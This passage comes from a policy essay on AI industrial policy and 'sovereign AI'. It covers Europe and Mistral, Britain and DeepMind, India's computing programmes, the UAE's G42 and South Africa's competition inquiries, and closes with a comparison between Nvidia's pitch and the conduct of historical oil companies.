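The institute moved towards Kak and West's position in its next work on Europe. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, published his report on the EU's competitiveness. He called for an extra €800 billion a year of public and private investment, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reorienting European AI and Innovation Policy* (2024). A month later the institute published a second collection, *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024), which opens with the question of what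 kind of digital future Europe wants and what part AI should play in it. Its contributors do not accept competitiveness and sovereignty as sufficient aims. One chapter, summarised by its contributors in Open Future's *Toward Public Digital Infrastructure* (2024), argues for strategic investment in public infrastructure, on the grounds that the interests of a few American and Chinese companies conflict with the health of European democracies. Another, according to the Green Web Foundation's *What should Europe's nascent industrial policy for AI mean?*, challenges myths about AI and sustainability and calls for Europe to redefine innovation around environmental justice.

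Draghi and the institute disagree about goals, so better data on growth would not settle their argument. A government that accepts Draghi's diagnosis will see a decade of falling behind as the main danger to Europe's public services, and will treat whether to build AI at all as a secondary question. The institute's contributors would reply that Europe should answer that question before spending €800 billion a year.

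The claim that regulation harms innovation is easier to examine, although both sides often combine several complaints. The free-market think tank cep, in *Europe's Path to Competitiveness in the Global AI Race*, blamed Europe's weakness in generative AI on poor hardware and on fragmented markets and regulation. Fragmented rules are a different problem from strict ones. A company that faces 27 national laws might well prefer one demanding European law, and the Commission made this argument for the AI Act. Strict rules can still do harm, but those who warned about them in 2023 were predicting an effect that nobody could yet observe.

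### Mistral in 2026

Mistral has since become a much stronger company than either its lobbyists or its critics implied. In September 2025, ASML invested €1.3 billion in it for a stake of about 11 percent. The investment made ASML the main shareholder, gave it a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, and raised Mistral's valuation to €11.7 billion, according to École Polytechnique, the French engineering school. A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. That round equaled about three-quarters of all the public money that France had promised for AI between 2018 and 2023.

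The Korean company Samsung led the round. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists the other investors, including Nvidia, the American venture capital firm a16z, funds managed by BlackRock, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as the European Commission's, was a co-leader. Microsoft is not on the list, though it may still own the small stake that its bonds were meant to convert into.

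Mistral has also become less dependent on other firms' clouds. Its flagship model, Mistral Large 4, has a trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company trained it over about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres. Mistral argues that this is modest computing power compared with what the large American laboratories have. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company released the model as open-weight in late October 2026, after three more weeks of training that raised its coding and cyber-defence scores.

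In blind comparisons that Mistral published with the weights, graders preferred Large 4's code to that of three leading Chinese open models, including DeepSeek's by 56 percent to 44. They preferred the code of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a closed American model, to Large 4's by 78 percent to 22. Large 4 also scored below two Chinese models on an index of cyber-security skills. Europe has a company at or near the front of open-weight AI, but its model is well behind the best American systems.

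Mistral is the strongest evidence in Europe against the collection's general argument. Public investors backed a challenger, and it grew without Microsoft absorbing it. Mistral also flourished after the EU adopted duties for foundation models, which makes the 2023 predictions of harm look exaggerated. This is a weak test, because investors were paying high prices for AI companies everywhere and may have expected gentle enforcement.

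Nvidia's position supports the argument. It supplies Mistral's processors and owns part of the company, so it profits from Mistral's spending as well as its success. Mistral intends to spend some of the new money on more computing, so European public funds are helping to pay for American chips, although they also own shares that may rise in value. The funds have probably not strengthened Nvidia much, since its sales to Mistral are a tiny part of its business.

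Von Thun could reasonably count Mistral as progress. Kak and West would probably point out that Europe's independent champion has built a very large general-purpose model, much like everyone else's. Mistral uses "sovereign" to mean that a customer controls its own data, models and computing. A bank in Seoul could have that kind of sovereignty, so it does not show whether Europe decides what AI is for.

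### DeepMind and the champion Britain sold

Britain had a potential champion much earlier in DeepMind, a London company known for teaching programs to learn by trial and error. Google bought it in January 2014 for about £400 million. Davies found that it came up in Parliament only once that year, months after the sale, in a House of Lords debate on research spending. In his 2018 post, Hogarth asked whether the government should have blocked the purchase, and whether it might still buy DeepMind back and make it independent. He later chaired the government's taskforce on advanced AI.

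Hogarth based his case on his view of AI as a strategic resource, and citation figures lend it some support. Without DeepMind, Britain's share of citations in the hundred leading recent AI papers falls from 7.2 percent to 1.9 percent. Britain, which calls itself third in the world in AI, thus owes much of that rank to a company that Google owns.

Davies thinks the question is framed wrongly. American venture capital had financed DeepMind from early on, and the company gave access to computing power as one reason for selling. If the government had blocked the sale, DeepMind would still have needed computing power from someone else. Buying it back has become harder because Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in 2023. The government would have to separate the two, persuade the researchers to stay, and pay for computing on Google's scale every year.

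Mistral complicates Davies's answer. It too took American venture capital and rented cloud computing, yet within about three years it was training a large model in its own data centres. A DeepMind that stayed British might have followed a similar path, though raising billions for an AI laboratory would have been much harder in 2014. Blocking the sale would have made sense only as part of a plan to pay for computing afterwards. Britain had no such plan, and two years later the government also let the Japanese company SoftBank buy the chip designer ARM.

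### Supercomputers, health data and the safety institute

Davies blames Britain's weakness partly on unstable government. Since 2010 the country had gone through eleven growth plans or industrial strategies under nine business secretaries and seven chancellors. Low public investment did as much harm. Britain had the third-largest share of the world's computing capacity in 2005, but by 2023 it ranked tenth, with 1.4 percent, behind Italy, Russia and Finland.

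The government responded with about $1.5 billion for public computing. In November 2023 Microsoft pledged £2.5 billion for AI infrastructure in Britain. Kak presents the two as complementary moves that lead back to industry. But Microsoft was promising its own money, and the sums alone do not show that the public programme caused the pledge or that Microsoft profits from the programme. Still, a single foreign company planned to spend about twice as much on AI infrastructure in Britain as the government had committed to public computing.

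Kak also quotes Davies as writing that the rush to build a public supercomputer offers "a fantasy of independence". In his chapter, Davies applies the phrase to the arms race, by which he means the belief that supporting British firms will make Britain a leader and that everyone will then benefit. He calls the computing plans "relatively conservative in global terms" and lists underinvestment among the country's problems. A minister relying on Kak's version might conclude that the supercomputer is a mistake, but Davies's argument leaves room for a larger one, provided that the government first decides what it is for.

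Davies is more critical of how Britain uses the data it already holds. The National Health Service (NHS) has unusually valuable patient data, and successive governments have tried to make such data easier for companies to use. Davies objects that they asked for little in exchange. Because nobody else has this data, the NHS could insist on privacy protections, fair prices or a public share in the resulting products. He gives no example of an AI incumbent that gained a lasting advantage from NHS data, so his evidence better supports the charge that governments bargained poorly than the charge that they entrenched Google. Easier access might also help small medical companies that have no data of their own.

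Davies is more tentative in criticizing the AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2023 to study the risks of advanced models. He credits it with bringing technical expertise into the state, but thinks it "risks essentially becoming the provider of voluntary services to large incumbent companies". Davies does not explain how this would happen, but an institute that depends on developers' consent to examine their models has to stay on good terms with them. The developers receive expert testing at public expense and some reassurance to offer customers, and they can decline to act on the results.

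The same tests may still protect the public, and smaller developers may benefit from methods that the institute develops on the largest models. A government also needs people who understand the technology before it can write sensible rules. Whether such an institute serves incumbents depends largely on what it can do when a company refuses to cooperate. The government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation left existing regulators to apply broad principles, and ministers were unwilling to give them new statutory powers.

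## India, the UAE and South Africa: sovereignty on foreign chips

Governments mean different things by "sovereign AI". Some want to own the machines that train and run models, or to control the data that their citizens and public offices produce. Others want models that local developers have built and can change. Some have the more modest aim of being able to leave a supplier that raises its prices or cuts off its service. A country can achieve one of these aims without the others. For example, a ministry that fills its own data centre with Nvidia chips controls the building but will need Nvidia again when the chips become obsolete.

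Singh and Sengupta (2025), who work at the consulting firm Accenture, argue in *Sovereign AI* that sovereignty is a matter of degree. They divide it into data, compute, models and norms (how well AI fits local languages and values), and imagine a government that shares a fixed budget among the four. Control over models depends partly on data and compute:

M = min{1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC}

Here x is spending on models, and a measures how well the country turns money into capability. D and C are its capacities in data and compute, each between 0 and 1, and θ is the extra control it gains from having both. Because the formula multiplies D by C, a country with many chips but no usable data gains nothing from the last term.

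The government also decides how open to be to foreign models, clouds and research, on a scale O from 0 to 1. The benefits of openness, g ln(1 + kO), grow ever more slowly, while the risks, pO, grow in proportion. The best level is the one at which a little more openness would add as much risk as benefit:

O* = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k

In this formula, α is the weight the government gives to sovereignty, and λ is its aversion to risk. Complete isolation is best only if the risks are high or the benefits are small. This is a clear argument for accepting some dependence, but the model leaves out much of what worries the AI Now Institute. A chip from Nvidia adds as much to C as one made at home. Openness is a single number, so dependence on one foreign supplier counts the same as dependence on five.

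### India's machines

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a technology minister, said in 2023 that he wanted "our own sovereign AI" and that India should not be satisfied with an AI industry driven by Google, Meta and Indian companies. In their essay for the AI Now Institute, Jyoti Panday and Mila T Samdub trace this wish to a doctrine of self-reliance that has guided Indian industrial policy since the 1950s.

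In 2023 the Indian government launched AIRAWAT, a supercomputer in Pune that offers computing to start-ups and researchers. It chose a public facility to avoid depending on Amazon's or Microsoft's clouds. But AIRAWAT has only 656 graphics processors (GPUs), all from Nvidia, while the machines Meta and Microsoft used to train their models had more than 10,000. Panday and Samdub still thought it useful because its prices were competitive, start-ups got a discount, and computing was so scarce that some Indian companies might otherwise have had none. The technology ministry then proposed a cluster of 25,000 GPUs in partnership with private companies. Panday and Samdub expected this plan to leave the existing distribution of power largely in place.

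The IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (a little over $1 billion), has since passed that number. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) counts 34,381 GPUs at 14 cloud providers. Companies supply the machines, and public money lowers the price for approved users. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

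| Computing | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| AIRAWAT, running for a whole year | 5.7 million |
| Training Mistral Large 4 (4,000 processors, about two months) | 5.8 million |
| Hours sanctioned for IndiaAI projects | 9.3 million |
| All 34,381 IndiaAI GPUs, running for a whole year | 301 million |

The comparison is rough because newer chips do more work in an hour, but the sanctioned hours would cover fewer than two training runs like Mistral's and would occupy the whole IndiaAI pool for only about eleven days. The developers of India's large models may have separate allocations. The companies supplying the GPUs can also seek other customers, and Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that they probably will. Public demand would then have helped private companies buy machines that they also rent to foreign customers, much as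 in Gabor's de-risking state.

The winning bidders offered GPUs from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google. Indian users therefore have more choice than they had with AIRAWAT, but all five suppliers are American, so the US government could restrict exports from all of them at once.

India is trying to build a chip industry. About a fifth of the world's chip designers work there, almost all of them for foreign companies. When Panday and Samdub wrote, the government was offering over $10 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing, but its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, admitted that India was far from being able to make GPUs. By June 2026 the government had unveiled twelve semiconductor projects worth ₹1.64 trillion, according to Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026). In July Vaishnaw promised more computing capacity, according to Times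 of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). For now, India depends on American chips for that added capacity.

### Indian languages and IndiaStack

Most Indian developers concentrate on Indian languages rather than trying to compete directly with the largest foreign models. India has 122 major languages. Bhashini, a public programme, provides companies with language data, and one of its main contributors is a project that Google runs with the Indian Institute of Science.

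The people who prepare such data may gain little from it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) cites hourly rates of $21.55 for German and $1.43 for Telugu, a language of southern India, at the data-labelling company Scale AI.

Panday and Samdub also point out that most Indian models are built on foreign ones, such as Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT, both of which they call proprietary. The two create different kinds of dependence. OpenAI can raise the price of GPT or withdraw it, whereas a company that has downloaded Llama can keep running and adapting it under Meta's licence. The Indian government is now paying for more local work. ANI reports that it has selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, 12 for large multimodal models and eight for small language models.

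This effort does little for outsourced services, India's largest technology business, although AI could automate much of that work. In a survey of more than seventy Indian generative AI start-ups, only 21 percent worked on text and chatbots. A larger share wrote software tools for businesses, which official policy has largely ignored.

The Indian government's main model for AI is IndiaStack, a set of public data platforms built over more than a decade. Aadhaar identifies people by their biometric data, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money between bank accounts. Private companies connect their own products to these platforms through standard software interfaces. The state pays to build and run the platforms, and companies gain customers they could not otherwise have reached so cheaply. Panday and Samdub expect AI companies to benefit in the same way, and also to gain training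 data.

Indian companies do not always lead on India's public digital systems. The AI Now Institute pointed out in January 2026 that two American-owned apps, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, dominate UPI, the public payments system. Their position is probably easier to challenge than a cloud provider's, since customers can change apps without changing banks. Chandrasekhar wanted to reserve a planned government data platform for Indian start-ups, which would favour them more directly.

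These platforms have also harmed citizens. Critics of Aadhaar say that it has shut some of the most vulnerable people out of public services and increased surveillance. Airport staff have enrolled passengers in DigiYatra, a facial recognition system, without their consent. A data protection law passed in 2023 gives the state and companies broad exemptions. At the 2026 summit, a panel covered in Outlook India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* warned that digital systems deepen exclusion when people lack physical and social access to them. This is good evidence about identification and welfare, but it only suggests that AI could cause similar harms, since Panday and Samdub find it unclear what the platforms have to offer AI.

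One episode in their essay counts against the editors' claim that industrial policy only strengthens incumbents. In early 2024, after Google's Gemini made controversial statements about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the technology ministry told companies to get permission before offering AI models to Indian users. Chandrasekhar said the order was aimed at large platforms. Indian models also made embarrassing mistakes but faced less scrutiny. The ministry dropped the requirement within weeks, but officials had shown they could use regulation against an American incumbent, though apparently to protect Modi's reputation rather than to promote competition.

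India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and presented itself as a "third way" between the United States and China. Shortly before the summit, the AI Now Institute asked whether Indian start-ups would be more than "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech companies". After the summit, *Beyond Impact Lingo* (Deshmukh and Samdub, 2026) reported vague commitments, new investments in data centres and India's alignment with Pax Silica, an American initiative to organise AI supply chains among friendly countries. Deshmukh and Samdub want communities to build smaller models for their own needs and pool their computing power. They don't estimate what this would cost or how many people it could serve, so their proposal is hard to compare with the IndiaAI Mission.

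### The UAE's security regime

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan is both the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and the chairman of G42, its leading AI company. In the report's chapter on the country, Islam Al Khatib argues that this overlap is typical. Al Khatib says the security services are central to designing AI policy because AI is useful for surveillance and because the rulers associate it with absolute sovereignty. G42 and its subsidiaries work in health, mapping and cloud computing, and one of them works with the interior ministry on civil defence. Al Khatib also connects G42 with ToTok, a messaging app suspected of spying for the state, but mistakenly calls it TikTok.

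Residents of the UAE have few ways to object. The state restricts trade unions, and the law forbids anyone to send government information to an organisation without a licence. In 2022 a newspaper owned by the deputy prime minister's firm dismissed most of its staff after reporting on anger over fuel prices. Kak wants industrial policy to be accountable to the public, but she doesn't explain how to achieve this in a country where the public cannot organise.

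Tahnoon's two positions are strong evidence that AI and security are connected, but they do not show that security officials decide what the AI industry builds. Al Khatib cites no internal documents that would show this. Some of the other evidence, such as the UAE's purchase of the Israeli spyware Pegasus, concerns surveillance more than industrial policy.

The UAE's great advantage is money. In early 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was seeking investors there and elsewhere for a chip venture that might have cost up to $7 trillion. He wanted to make OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia, so Gulf capital could in principle have funded a competitor. Because the UAE can offer such sums, it can ask for more in return than India or South Africa can.

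Al Khatib thinks the UAE uses this position to deal with both Washington and Beijing and to become a power centre itself. In 2023 G42's investment fund bought a stake of more than $100 million in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. But the same year American intelligence agencies warned about G42's work with Chinese companies, and its chief executive promised to phase out Chinese hardware so that it could keep buying American chips.

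The UAE has since gained a great deal from choosing the United States. In May 2025 G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other companies announced Stargate UAE, a cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi. G42 was to build the first gigawatt for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The whole campus could reach 5 gigawatts and hold 2.5 million Nvidia chips, according to Syed and colleagues. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is 1.4 percent of the number the campus could hold, although American companies can get their own licences. The UAE supplies the land, energy and much of the money, but the US government decides how quickly it gets the chips.

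Cooling the chips in a desert also takes a lot of water. Syed and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 1,024 GPUs with evaporative cooling would use 34.3 million litres of water a year in the UAE, which gets 42 percent of its drinking water from desalination. Submerging the hardware in cooling fluid would cut water use by 98 percent.

### Jais and Falcon

G42 released Jais, an Arabic language model, in August 2023. Al Khatib accepts that it offers something valuable to 400 million Arabic speakers, but worries about its training data, which includes news and social media. Automated accounts linked to the UAE have spread propaganda about the coup in Sudan and the war in Yemen, and a model trained on Arabic social media may absorb some of it. Al Khatib doesn't report any test for this, such as comparing Jais's answers about Sudan and Yemen with those of other models.

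The UAE's other well-known model, Falcon, comes from the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body, though Al Khatib at one point attributes it to G42. The institute called Falcon open, but the licence for its largest version stopped cloud companies such as Amazon from selling access to it. Al Khatib calls this an illusion of openness. The restriction made Falcon less open, but it also kept an American incumbent from profiting freely from a model that the Emirati state had paid for. A government that wants to avoid strengthening incumbents might sensibly copy this restriction.

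### South Africa's plans and its competition inquiry

South Africa wants to lead the continent in AI. A presidential commission set up in 2019 called for an "Africa-centric strategy", and the AI Institute of South Africa opened in 2022 with projects in mining, farming, health care, visas and criminal justice. Sandra Makumbirofa, writing for the AI Now Institute, found no detailed information on the projects' uses, budgets or progress. The University of Johannesburg, which co-founded the institute, hopes to become a leading African hub, but neither it nor the government has defined how to measure success. South Africa was 77th in the world for AI readiness in 2023, behind Mauritius and Egypt, according to the international rankings that officials like to cite.

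The commission's plan also does not explain how new technology would help with crime, inequality, unreliable electricity or unemployment, which affects about a third of the workforce. An AI strategy that depends on data centres could fail because of power cuts alone, although these eased greatly from March 2024 as the state utility, Eskom, got more electricity from its power stations. Skills are scarce too. In the 2022 national examinations, only 55 percent of candidates passed mathematics, which required a mark of 30 percent.

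Kak takes from Kapczynski and Michaels the idea that governments should attach conditions to their support. Makumbirofa's history also shows how such conditions can fail. In 2016 South Africa raised the minimum share of Black ownership in its technology code from 25 to 30 percent. Companies need a good rating under the wider empowerment policy to get some financing and incentives, but gaps in enforcement let them earn that rating without changing who ran them. Much of the benefit went to wealthier Black households. Conditions on AI subsidies could fail in the same way if officials check only what is easy to count.

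The Competition Commission did better without spending anything on AI. In 2021 it opened an inquiry into online platforms, including app stores, travel agencies and food delivery, and in July 2023 it imposed binding remedies. Google may no longer favour its own products over smaller South African platforms. Booking.com had to drop clauses that stopped hotels from offering lower prices on their own websites. Within months Google agreed with the tourism department to improve the listing of small travel businesses. Makumbirofa does not report whether those businesses gained customers, but the inquiry did change Google's behaviour. A second inquiry, into platforms and the news media, ended in November 2025, when Google agreed to a package worth about R688 million for South African media.

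Neither inquiry gave South Africa its own chips or models, and a national regulator can deal with app stores more easily than with the world market for GPUs. But for a country with little money, limiting foreign companies through rules on conduct may be cheaper than trying to replace them. Makumbirofa also asked for a proper AI policy. In August 2024 the communications department published a National AI Policy Framework, which set out directions for a later policy but created no binding duties.

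### What partial independence is worth

All three countries could gain from public investment without making their own GPUs. AIRAWAT can save start-ups money on computing, even though Nvidia profited from the sale of the machine. Subsidies for cloud providers' customers can also save them money, provided that the providers do not raise their prices to match.

Models for neglected languages are perhaps the best argument for local investment. SEA-LION, a model developed by the Singaporean government, reportedly outperforms leading companies' models on Indonesian languages. Speakers benefit no matter who made the chips, as long as someone can afford to run the model. The demand for local models can also be political. South Koreans began to call for their own after GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, islands that South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed. Such a demand can serve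 a government that wants to promote its own version of history as easily as a public that wants accurate answers.

Bargaining power is harder to get. A public cluster that can serve a twentieth of a country's demand helps its own users but gives a cloud company little reason to cut prices for everyone else. It becomes a credible alternative only if it can grow quickly and customers can move their software to it. Computing at home can also emit more carbon. Syed and colleagues estimate that a year's work on 1,024 GPUs emits 13,795 tonnes of carbon dioxide on India's grid and 412 tonnes on Swedish power. Control over a hospital's records may justify the extra emissions, but they are harder to justify for work that no foreign government would want to see or interrupt.

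### Nvidia's product and the oil companies

Nvidia defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says every country needs it. By this definition, a country can be sovereign while buying every chip from Nvidia. Yew and colleagues studied the company's blog posts on the subject from 2019 to December 2025, along with material from cloud companies and model developers. They compared this material with the methods American and British oil companies used in the Middle East before governments there nationalised the industry.

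Yew and colleagues found that oil companies once made promises similar to those of today's technology companies. Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership and presented itself as indispensable to building a modern nation. Nvidia also speaks of partnership and national leadership, and has lobbied Japan to generate more electricity for AI. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company settled royalty disputes with complicated formulas, which kept the argument about the calculation rather than British control of the oil. Yew and colleagues see a parallel in American cloud companies that sell encryption and local storage as "sovereignty controls". These may protect a customer's data from some intruders, but the provider can still cut off the service, and American law may require it to hand over data.

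Yew and colleagues compare AI training with the training oil companies gave local workers. The oil companies taught them to operate particular machines but kept research and engineering elsewhere, so producing countries still needed foreign experts after taking ownership. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. If they learn mainly to use Nvidia's tools, India gains skilled workers but finds it harder to change supplier. Companies that use NeMo, Nvidia's software for building models, in commercial products need a licence that starts at $4,500 per GPU per year, which would come to about $3 million a year for a machine of AIRAWAT's size. Yew and colleagues suggest that governments measure how much of the training would be useful on other companies' hardware.

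The comparison with oil has limits, some of which its proponents acknowledge. Oil companies had to go where the oil was, while AI companies bring their product to the customer, so the host country has less to withhold unless, like the UAE, it has capital and energy that the companies need. Oil also offers some encouragement to supporters of partial independence, because Saudi Arabia eventually took over Aramco and kept the revenue. But an oil field keeps producing after a government seizes it, whereas the chips in a seized data centre would lose much of their value within a few years, and the government would have to ask the same suppliers for new ones.
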